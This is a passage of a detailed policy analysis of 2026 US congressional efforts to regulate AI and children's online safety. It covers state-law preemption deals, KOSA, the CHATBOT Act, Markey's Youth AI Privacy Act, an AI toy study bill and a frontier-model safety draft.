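The White House's main concession was the duty of care, because its March framework had warned against rules that lead to excessive litigation. On 24 June, Axios quoted Blackburn as saying she was "grateful the White House has signaled its support for the duty of care". Axios also reported that factions within the administration disagreed about how much state law the deal should override.

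Blackburn conceded more than her public statements suggested. Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, reported that in April she had named two red lines, the Senate's KOSA and the GUARD Act. By mid-June the GUARD Act was missing from the package, and conservative family groups were lobbying to put it back. Her spokesperson also did not mention repealing Section 230, which had been in her March draft. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* noted that political bias in AI models, the "conservatives" in her four C's, was also no longer mentioned in the reporting.

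She had a personal reason to want a deal because she was running for governor of Tennessee against another member of Congress, and Trump had endorsed neither. The IAPP thought a legislative victory would help her in Tennessee. Her Senate term lasts until 2031, so she could lose the race and keep her seat. If a deal passed and she won, she could govern a state whose AI laws she had helped Congress limit.

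The deal would also have put Democrats in an awkward position. When Blackburn included KOSA in her March draft, the IAPP predicted that it would test Blumenthal in particular, who would have to explain turning down a bill he had spent years trying to pass. This pressure was the strongest part of the White House's plan, because the package could not get 60 votes in the Senate without Democrats.

### The Great American AI Act

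The House draft is 269 pages long and has four other co-sponsors, two from each party. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws. Trahan, who had supported stricter oversight of AI, wrote that she was moved by Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that the AI company Anthropic announced in April.

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. The draft would also preserve product liability claims and laws that apply generally, such as those on civil rights, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material.

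According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. It would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, including California's SB 53. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The three states would lose their own safety laws, although their attorneys general could enforce the federal replacement.

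That replacement is fairly demanding. Developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life were in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

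These large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by the centre. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a first audit due within a year of enactment, with another every six months. The auditor would see unredacted company documents, check whether the company was following the law and its own plan, and judge whether the plan was adequate. The centre could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. Auditors could refer violations to the US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe were imminent, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

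In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that this would improve on the state laws. Illinois also requires audits, but it doesn't license auditors, and companies choose and pay their own. Bullock expected auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal regulator could set minimum standards and revoke the licences of auditors who fell below them. However, a company could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then perhaps ignore the findings, because the draft doesn't clearly penalise inadequate safety measures.

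DLA Piper noted that the rules on safety plans and audits would expire after three years, along with the override of state laws. If Congress did nothing by then, states could regulate AI development again, but the federal rules would be gone.

### What would happen to California's chatbot law?

States had kept passing laws on children and chatbots while Congress argued. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to Trump's December 2025 executive order, because in it he asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to offer crisis resources to users who talk about harming themselves. Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or violence, and New Hampshire has extended its child endangerment law to chatbots, the ABA Journal reported.

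California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and can maintain a relationship over many conversations, according to ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025). Operators must make certain disclosures and have a protocol for users in crisis. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* called SB 243 the first state law on companion chatbots with protections specifically for young people.

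Under the Great American AI Act, the disclosures and the crisis protocol look safe, because they concern a chatbot already in public use. DLA Piper thought that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected. The rule on sexual material is a little harder to classify, because an operator could comply either by filtering the chatbot's replies after release or by fine-tuning the model beforehand, which the draft counts as development. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that the line between the two is hard to draw when a law requires changes to a model's training or design. But SB 243 requires a result and lets the company choose the method, so it doesn't "specifically" regulate development and should survive.

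A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have been more exposed to preemption. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it would have kept minors off any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with a child. The bill was written as a rule about who may use a product, and the House draft allows such rules. But a company would have had to test and train its model before release to comply, so it could have argued that the bill regulated development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to work on another.

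The White House's deal with Blackburn is harder to assess without a text. Joel Thayer, the president of the Digital Progress Institute, believed from public reports that it would use conflict preemption, which removes only state laws that directly interfere with federal law. In *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, Thayer (2026) contrasted this with a federal floor and with field preemption, which mostly shuts states out of a whole subject. On this reading, California's SB 243 would survive easily, because KOSA probably doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots and so contains little for SB 243 to conflict with.

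But "subject-matter" preemption sounds closer to field preemption, only for a shorter list of subjects. If it works that way and the list includes chatbots, SB 243 could be preempted even though a company could easily obey both laws. This is a problem for the family groups that wanted to add the GUARD Act, because adding it would make companion chatbots a federal subject. State laws like California's might then be at risk unless Congress also kept the act's clause protecting equally strong state laws.

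| Federal text | Which state laws it would override | Likely effect on SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz's original moratorium, June 2025 | Most laws that single out AI, for ten years, in states that take the federal money | Suspended if California took the money |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws that impose undue burdens, with a disputed exception for child safety | Survives only if the exception covers laws written for AI |
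| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Conflicting laws, except stricter protections for minors | Survives |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Conflicting laws; states may give under-13s more protection | Survives, with some room for argument about teenagers |
| Great American AI Act | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Very probably survives |
| KIDS Act, as passed by the House | Conflicting laws; states may be stricter | Survives |
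| White House deal with Blackburn | Unpublished | Depends on the text |

Most of the 2026 proposals would therefore leave a law like SB 243 in place. The Great American AI Act would instead displace laws such as SB 53, an outcome much of the industry had wanted from the start.

### Was the price high enough?

Opponents of both trades thought states would give up too much. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the House draft's override a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states already did far more on child safety.

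Carson's description is accurate for rules on AI development, because states could not go further for three years, however fast the technology changed. Steinhauser's point about children is weaker, because the draft would not affect most of the state laws in question. Obernolte and Trahan replied that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", so a person's protection should not depend on their zip code.

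Bullock supported the federal half of the draft but opposed the draft as written. He thought that if it replaced only the three state safety laws with stronger federal versions, most of the AI safety community would accept it and many child-safety advocates might stop opposing it. However, he doubted that a court would read it so narrowly. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent for what it covers. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by naming the laws it meant to replace.

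The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission's complaint that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the issue. Labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, although it would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Groups representing the industry opposed it as well, and Bullock joked that everyone hated the bipartisan draft.

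Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Four days later, the White House's talks with Blackburn showed that it preferred a different approach. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

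Conservative family groups liked much of what Blackburn was getting but wanted more. They asked for the GUARD Act and the SCREEN Act, which would require age verification on pornography sites. One conservative leader with reservations about preemption told The Daily Signal that this was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against AI companies. State lawmakers across the country had protested during the previous attempt at preemption, according to Axios.

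Thayer offered these groups a useful test, that "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". By that test, they could accept a narrow override in exchange for KOSA and age checks in app stores. An override of the whole field would also require the SCREEN and GUARD Acts, and he called that "a tall order for Congress".

His preference for conflict preemption over a floor is less convincing. He said it would give the country much more uniform rules, but a stricter state law usually doesn't conflict with a federal one if companies can obey both. A court might still strike down the state law for obstructing Congress's purpose. But unless Congress made that purpose clear, companies would face much the same mixture of state laws as under a floor.

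### The objection from free-speech groups

The James Madison Institute wanted relief from state AI laws but urged the White House to reject the offer. It called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because Americans would lose freedom to speak online. Biometric Update raised a related concern that age checks would create new identity and surveillance risks for adults as well as minors.

In April, after the verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico, Blackburn had answered the speech objection by telling Mitchell that "the court has spoken" on addictive design and that protecting children from it does not infringe free speech. This goes too far, because the juries decided whether companies had broken state law, which does not settle whether the First Amendment allows a federal duty of care. Her argument is stronger for limits on features such as autoplay than for limits on which posts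 a platform recommends.

ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) objected to combining the bills. ITIF supported preemption and said removing the moratorium in 2025 had been a mistake, but it warned that tying preemption to KOSA and the NO FAKES Act could "sabotage the ongoing debate" on each of them. The warning had some force, at least for the NO FAKES Act. A singer's right to sue over a cloned voice has little to do with notifications on a teenager's phone, yet a senator who disliked either measure would have a reason to reject both. Raw Story reported that Cruz himself blocked a Blackburn bill on the right to sue over deepfakes that autumn.

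### Cruz changes his position

Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office on 20 July. Blackburn said afterwards that she wanted to get the agreement "across the finish line before the end of the year", but the president did not endorse her package. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) counted only 33 days left in the year when both chambers were due to work. Politico's anonymous sources described Cruz as wary of the package's chances in the Senate. Cruz had said that day that he didn't think it had the votes, according to *Senate Commerce will markup Blackburn's package of AI and kids safety bills*, a forum post relaying a Punchbowl News report.

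On 21 July Cruz was much more encouraging. He said that if Blackburn introduced her bill with narrow preemption, "it's my intention to mark it up", and that he expected to support it. NAMIC (2026), a trade association for insurers, called this a "pivot" from his earlier stance.

The offer differed from Cruz's earlier position in two ways. In June, he had told Politico that he was planning a markup for bills with "a real chance of passing into law" and would choose them based on bipartisan agreement. A package that lacked the votes would have failed that test. He had also spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws, so a bill with a narrow override would have given him much less than he had wanted.

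The promise still committed him to little. Blackburn had not introduced the bill, and it was open to interpretation how narrow its preemption had to be. Duball reported that Cruz was considering a markup on 29 July, but NAMIC thought other committee business, including a bill on college athletes' rights to their names and images, could delay it, perhaps until September.

Four days later Cruz was in Ankeny, Iowa, to campaign for Ashley Hinson, a House Republican running for the Senate. He told parents at a roundtable that he was working on a bill he called "chatbot KOSMA", after the initials of his Kids Off Social Media Act. It would let parents decide whether their children could use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and would let parents read the conversations, according to States Newsroom's *Sen. Ted Cruz calls for regulating kids' use of AI chatbots* (2026). This closely matches the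 CHATBOT Act, which he had introduced in April. His committee's staff had expected the text of that act to change.

Ryan Weldon, a Republican Iowa legislator, told the panel that businesses in Iowa had worried state limits on minors' use of chatbots might also cover customer service bots. Cruz's April bill exempts those bots. Weldon also wanted Congress to reward companies for making safe products, which neither Cruz's bill nor Blackburn's package was designed to do.

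Cruz told the parents that regulation had to leave room for the industry to grow because the United States was competing with China, and whichever country won, "the values of that country are going to suffuse AI". In 2025 he and his allies had used the race with China to argue for blocking state laws. In Ankeny, according to States Newsroom, he used it to argue for balance and did not mention state laws or Blackburn's package.

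## What the Senate Commerce Committee approved on 5 August 2026

Cruz held his markup on 5 August, a week after the date he had been considering. The committee took up five separate bills on children and technology and approved four of them by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Blackburn's package, which would override state AI laws, was not on the agenda.

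Two of the four, KOSA and Cruz's CHATBOT Act, had been on his list in May. The other two were Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey's bill on how chatbots use minors' personal data and Illinois Democrat Tammy Duckworth's bill on toys that contain chatbots.

Parents sat in the front row with photographs of the children they had lost. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked them to stand, and they called out their children's names, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026).

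### The bill on pornography websites

The fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would make pornography websites verify users' ages and keep minors out. Conservative family groups had wanted it added to Blackburn's deal. Cruz told the committee that a very similar bill had passed the House and that the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law. Cantwell said she could not support the bill "as written today".

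All 15 Republicans voted for the bill and all 13 Democrats voted against it, but it stayed in committee. The committee announced that the bill would need a second vote to comply with Senate rules on in-person attendance. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, and Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*, blamed the lack of a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be in the room.

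Another Senate rule, which requires a majority of the members present to support a bill, may also have played a part. Casper mentions four proxy votes, cast on behalf of absent senators. If all four were Republican votes, the bill's opponents in the room outnumbered its supporters 13 to 11.

Better attendance would solve that problem. The party-line vote is a bigger one, because the bill would need Democratic votes on the Senate floor and no Democrat on the committee supported it.

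### KOSA keeps its duty of care

Cruz had promised parents in May that he would get KOSA through his committee and then the Senate. He fulfilled the first part of that promise when the committee approved the bill by voice vote.

Blackburn's substitute replaced the bill's text but kept its basic design, conceding nothing to the House on the main point in dispute. The Congressional Research Service compared the amended bill with the House's KIDS Act later in August. The amended bill still has the duty of care, the longer list of harms, and the coverage of games, messaging apps and video streaming. Its knowledge standard and deadlines for answering reports of harm also match the 2025 text.

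She told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, which she called "toothless". Cruz told reporters that he preferred the Senate's language too, according to Whiteboard Advisors. In June, Cantwell had worried that he might take up the KIDS Act instead.

Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, wanted to require platforms to report how much public-service advertising on mental health they carry. He withdrew the amendment so that KOSA could pass as "a clean bill", according to LaCasse in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*.

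Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said KOSA would be the most important new law protecting children online in nearly 30 years. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the committee that the duty of care was probably unconstitutional. It also feared that platforms would start verifying ages, and that the harm would fall disproportionately on LGBTQ+ or disabled young people. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech".

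The FTC would have to publish guidance, with examples, on when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. Clear guidance could ease the worry about age checks, because a cautious company would have less reason to check every user's age. The House bill requires no such guidance, although its "should have known" standard arguably needs it more.

### What changed in the CHATBOT Act

The version of Cruz's bill that the committee approved would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or helping them to kill themselves. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parents of those with family accounts. The April version gave parents many controls but set no rules for what a chatbot could tell a child about suicide or sex.

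These are the most important changes to the bill, because they address what the bereaved families allege in their lawsuits. How much they would achieve depends partly on wording. In his remarks, Cruz described a duty to stop chatbots from "facilitating suicidal ideation", while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* describes a duty to keep them from "materially assisting suicide". Both descriptions would cover a chatbot that helped a teenager plan a suicide, as the Raines say ChatGPT did, but the committee's narrower one might not cover a chatbot that agreed with a teenager that life was hopeless but did not discuss methods.

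Companies would also have to recognise when a child is in danger. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine found that chatbots responded well to direct statements such as "I want to die" but consistently failed when distress was subtler or developed over time. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reported this finding in connection with Markey's bill, but it applies at least as much to Cruz's. A company could argue that it had made reasonable efforts even if it regularly missed the less obvious cases.

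A teenager without a family account would get the crisis referral, but nobody would have to tell the parents. Parents with a family account would apparently get the alerts in addition to access to every conversation, since Cruz still described these accounts as a way for parents to oversee what their children do.

The committee adopted the new text as a substitute by Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, then added two amendments by Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The committee did not describe Kim's changes. Cruz mentioned the new suicide and obscenity rules in his prepared remarks, so they probably came from the substitute rather than Kim's amendments.

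Some of the ideas may have come from the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), which Curtis and Schiff introduced on 23 June. Both were already co-sponsoring the CHATBOT Act, and Curtis helped write the substitute. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), their bill would require companies to have a written protocol for offering crisis resources and notifying parents when a minor is at risk of imminent harm. The CHATBOT Act's new rules closely resemble this, except that notifying parents depends on a family account.

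The stricter parts of the SAFE KIDS Act do not appear in the committee's descriptions of the approved bill. Curtis and Schiff wanted companies to assess the risks before letting children use a chatbot, and to pay for an independent safety audit every year. They also wanted to ban chatbots from imitating human emotions in ways that isolate children or make them dependent. This last rule would restrict the companion chatbots that Hawley wants to ban outright, but would still let teenagers use them.

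AASA, the school superintendents' association, generally supported the CHATBOT Act but withheld a formal endorsement until a floor vote, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2026). In *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, Reason Foundation objected to the April text because it would lock default settings at their most restrictive levels and lead companies to collect more sensitive data. The approved bill keeps the restrictive defaults. The new rule on obscene material should be fairly easy to defend in court, since the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but a rule against "facilitating suicidal ideation" would be harder because it could cover lawful discussion of despair.

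### Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act

Markey's bill limits what companies may do with a minor's data and bans features that keep minors chatting. It covers companies that build chatbots or make them available, when they know a user is under 18. It uses the same knowledge standard as the CHATBOT Act and would not require companies to verify ages.

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) is Markey's substitute before the committee amended it. It applies to any chatbot that simulates interpersonal interaction, even if the chatbot is not a service's main function. It would therefore cover a chatbot inside a social media app, which the CHATBOT Act probably did not in April. But Markey's definition does not exempt customer service bots, a concern for the Iowa businesses that Weldon told Cruz about.

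Personal data includes what a user types or uploads, if a company can reasonably link it to that person, and whatever the company infers from it. Under Markey's substitute, companies could not:

- advertise to a minor, or have the chatbot recommend a product because of a financial connection with the seller;
- use a minor's data to build a profile of their personality or behaviour;
- train AI models on the data, or give it to someone else for training;
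- use what the minor types for anything except replying, and finding or addressing risks of harm.

The ban on advertising goes further than the April text of Cruz's bill, which still allowed advertisements matched to a teenager's latest message.

Markey's bill would also ban rewards, badges, notifications, unprompted messages, and "typing" bubbles that make a chatbot look like a person at a keyboard. Parents could not turn these features back on, whereas Cruz's bill would let them turn on several of the same ones. The company would have to tell minors at the start of each conversation that the chatbot isn't human, and tell them again when they return to a conversation after 24 hours.

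Markey's substitute would let minors use a chatbot without a parent's consent. It would require consent only for letting the chatbot remember more.

### How long a chatbot may remember a child

The bill introduced in March left the FTC to limit how long a chatbot could use a minor's data to shape its replies. Markey agreed to drop this provision, and his substitute sets the limits itself. A chatbot could use a minor's personal data only from the current session. A session would start with the minor's first message and end 12 hours after the latest one or three days after the first, whichever came first. Messages from the chatbot would not extend the session.

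A teenager who chats from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. on Monday and returns on Tuesday afternoon would therefore start a new session. If the teenager also wrote at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the Monday session would continue, but it would have to end by 4 p.m. on Thursday. A parent could consent to longer periods, up to 30 days in all. The company would have to explain the risks first, and could not refuse service to a family that declined.

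Cruz moved to remove the 30-day maximum. He accepted that a default period made sense but said that parents should be able to choose a different one or opt out of automatic deletion. He argued that a long memory could make a chatbot more useful for purposes such as learning a language. Markey replied that 30 days was "a reasonable guardrail" against what would effectively be a permanent memory, and Cantwell also objected to unlimited memory.

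Cruz's amendment passed 15 to 13 on party lines. Casper reported that the cap survived, but the committee lists the amendment as adopted, and LaCasse reports the vote count.

Cruz has a point that the memory limit would make AI tutors less useful, because they would forget a pupil's mistakes every few days. The bill would apply the same limit to French lessons and to confessions of self-harm. But a parent who agreed to a longer memory for French would also be agreeing to it for everything else, and the sponsors of both bills accept that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A better compromise might have been to let parents allow a longer memory only for schoolwork, if companies can reliably separate it from other conversations.

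Markey's strict limit also creates a safety risk. A chatbot that cannot use last week's messages may miss distress that develops slowly, which the chatbots in the Stanford study handled badly. His substitute lets companies process older messages to identify and address risks of harm, but a separate clause bars them from using those messages to affect a reply. A company could probably alert a parent because of something a child wrote ten days ago, but it is less clear whether the chatbot could mention a crisis line for the same reason.

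### Who could sue under Markey's bill

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. The states would have more power than under the April text of the CHATBOT Act, which left the advertising rules to the FTC alone. Markey's substitute also let parents sue for violations of its main rules and claim punitive damages.

The committee removed the parents' right to sue from the bill, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC had endorsed the bill and still welcomed the vote. The committee adopted one amendment by Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and two by Lummis, but did not announce which of the three removed the right to sue.

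Business groups had lobbied against private lawsuits. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw argued that such suits produce inconsistent results and divert money from compliance. That is a fair concern about a new law with many untested terms. But without these suits, a family with clear evidence of a violation would have to sue under existing state law, as the Raines did, or persuade a public agency to act.

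Privacy groups disagreed about the approach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expected special rules for minors to lead to age checks, as it had expected of the House bill, and argued that protecting all users equally would be better. Morgan Wilsmann of Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, replied that Markey had avoided age-verification requirements and "concerning content restrictions".

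Giving adults and children the same protections would remove any need to know a user's age. This would work well for rules such as the ban on training with private conversations, which many adults would also welcome. But few adults would want a chatbot that forgets them after three days, so Congress would still need separate memory rules for adults and children.

### Toys that contain chatbots

Duckworth wrote the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. It defines an AI-enabled toy as one with a chatbot that can hold open-ended conversations. This would cover a teddy bear that answers whatever a child asks but not a doll that plays recorded phrases. The definition also excludes chatbots with a narrow purpose and educational products that cannot discuss anything outside a set curriculum.

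The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026) would give the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, six months to begin a study of AI toys. The study would examine physical, mental, emotional and social injuries to children of different ages, how children learn with the toys outside school, whether families use the parental controls, and how companies market the toys and handle children's data. The bill does not require anyone to test a toy before selling it.

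Within two years of enactment, the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates toys, would have to send Congress a joint action plan. The plan would recommend laws or regulations, including any rules on telling buyers that a toy contains a chatbot and on periodic independent reviews. The study has a start date but no deadline, so the agencies could have to write their plan before they have its results.

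*Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, states that AI toys currently face no child-safety testing. This is too broad, because a toy with a chatbot must still meet the ordinary rules on dangers such as choking and toxic materials. At the markup, Duckworth said more accurately that those rules don't adequately cover emotional or social harm. Her bill would not fill that gap by itself. If Congress waited for the action plan before writing rules, children could use unregulated chatbot toys for several more years.

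### No broad override of state AI laws

None of the four bills appears to override state AI laws broadly. Markey's bill preserves any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does, and Duckworth's does not mention state law. As introduced, KOSA and the CHATBOT Act would have overridden only conflicting state laws, and neither Cruz nor the Congressional Research Service described a wider override in the amended versions. That day, the Chamber of Commerce was still asking the committee for a single national standard.

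California's SB 243 would probably survive all four bills. It requires a protocol for users in crisis, which Markey's bill does not, but it lacks his bill's ban on advertising to minors, so a court would have to decide whether "at least as protective" in Markey's clause refers to the state law as a whole or to each rule separately. Even if SB 243 failed that test, California could argue that companies can obey both laws. None of the four bills covers advanced models, the subject of California's SB 53.

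The vote mostly hurt the bargain between Blackburn and the White House. The committee approved KOSA with no recorded objections and without the preemption that the White House wanted in return for supporting the bill. Senators who wanted KOSA therefore had less reason to accept preemption in exchange for a Senate vote.

They still needed the House, where the 2024 bill had died and where the White House's support could help a good deal. The override could also return in a larger bill. *Kids Online Safety Act advances in US Senate with duty-of-care provision* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that senators hoped to build a broader package on children's online safety. The other parts of Blackburn's deal, the NO FAKES Act and age checks by app stores, had not been on the committee's agenda either.

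### Objections to the package as a whole

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and Markey's bill. In CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026), Brian McMillan said "Parents, not politicians" should make the main decisions about a family's technology, and the association pointed to the many tools parents already have. Amy Bos of NetChoice rejected the idea that restricting minors' access to digital tools will keep them safe, which she saw as the bills' premise.

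CCIA's argument is stronger against Markey's fixed rules than against the CHATBOT Act, which leaves most choices to parents. Existing tools are also less dependable than CCIA suggests. The Congressional Research Service noted that no federal law requires platforms to keep offering their voluntary safeguards, and cited a study in which some child-safety features did not work as described.

The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bills would extend some privacy protections to under-18s but would not create enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. They were right about that gap, although rules that broad would have been much harder to pass by voice vote.

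### The four bills compared

For KOSA and the CHATBOT Act, the entries on enforcement and state law describe the bills as introduced.

| Bill | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who enforces it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA | Social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming that under-17s are likely to use | Reasonable care to prevent listed harms from design features | FTC; state attorneys general for the other safeguards, but not the duty of care | Overrides conflicting laws only |
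| CHATBOT Act | Chatbot companies that know a user is under 18 | Family accounts for under-13s, parental consent for teenagers, and reasonable efforts against obscene material and help with suicide | FTC; state attorneys general for family accounts and consent | Overrides conflicting laws; states may give under-13s more protection |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Companies that build or offer chatbots and know a user is under 18 | No advertising, profiling or training on minors' data; limits on memory and compulsive features | FTC and state attorneys general | Keeps state laws that are at least as protective |
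| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | The National Academies, the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission; no duties for toy makers | A study and a joint action plan | No enforcement provision | No provision |

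## The Senate floor, the defence bill and the election, August to December 2026

The committee voted on 5 August to send KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and the two smaller bills to the full Senate. Neither KOSA nor the CHATBOT Act appears to have had a floor vote by 5 December. Meanwhile, senators had turned to the dangers of the most advanced AI models, and in the November elections the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027.

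### Why the bills waited

KOSA almost certainly had the votes, since its 76 co-sponsors were well above the 60 needed to end debate, but getting to a vote was harder. Any opponent could block an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, and three senators had voted against it in 2024. Without unanimous consent, Thune would have had to find floor time in an autumn when many senators wanted to be at home campaigning. He had helped introduce the bill in 2025, so he probably had no objection to its contents.

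Likely disagreement with the House gave senators another reason to hesitate. Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, on the day of the committee vote, that lawmakers still had to work out their differences with the House. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* also predicted a clash with the House package. The Senate could pass KOSA alone, or add its text to the KIDS Act and send that back. Either way, the House would have to accept a duty of care that it had expressly ruled out in June.

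A Senate vote in September would have left the two chambers three months to bargain, rather than the few weeks they had by December. Another big majority might still have achieved little, since the one in 2024 had not moved House leaders.

The CHATBOT Act was further from agreement than KOSA. The House had passed nothing like Cruz's family accounts, so he would have had to persuade its members to accept a new scheme, while KOSA's sponsors were asking them to strengthen one they had already approved.

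### The September draft on the most advanced models

Cruz had also scheduled a committee vote on AI legislation before the August recess. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, he cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. After the recess he returned to AI, but this work did not address children.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Reuters then obtained the terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were leading the negotiations. Klobuchar, a Democrat, had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Cruz.

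According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, the bill would put a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. The US companies Reuters named were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on biological and nuclear threats. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, but a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. The bill would also override state AI laws, but no published text showed which ones.

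This duty of care would be harder to enforce than KOSA's. If a company's autoplay feature keeps teenagers awake, the FTC can examine the harm they have already suffered. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe has to judge a developer by its tests and precautions instead. The main dispute in the talks was over who should do the testing. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies did all the testing themselves, the government would decide whether to block a model largely on evidence chosen by its developer. But with government testing, a shortage of qualified staff could delay safe models.

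Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let companies avoid federal rules for up to ten years. About a year later, he was negotiating over a power to stop them from releasing a product. The two positions are compatible, since the new bill would apply to only a few companies and the sandbox is open to any. But he had previously preferred rules that specify exactly what a company must do, and a duty to prevent catastrophe leaves much more to judgment.

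The draft also offered a better-matched trade than the one Blackburn and the White House had discussed in June. People who had defended state laws on advanced models, such as California's SB 53, would lose those laws but get federal rules on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan had offered a similar trade in the House. How fair the trade would be depends on which state laws the draft would override. If they also included laws on chatbots or discrimination, Congress would again be overriding some state laws without replacing them.

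The change let senators consider KOSA without arguing about preemption at the same time. But it also reduced the bargaining power of KOSA's supporters in the House, because Republicans who wanted preemption no longer needed a children's package to get it.

On 16 September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but warned that they might not do so quickly. Congress had passed no law regulating AI development by the November election.

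### Cruz blocks two AI bills

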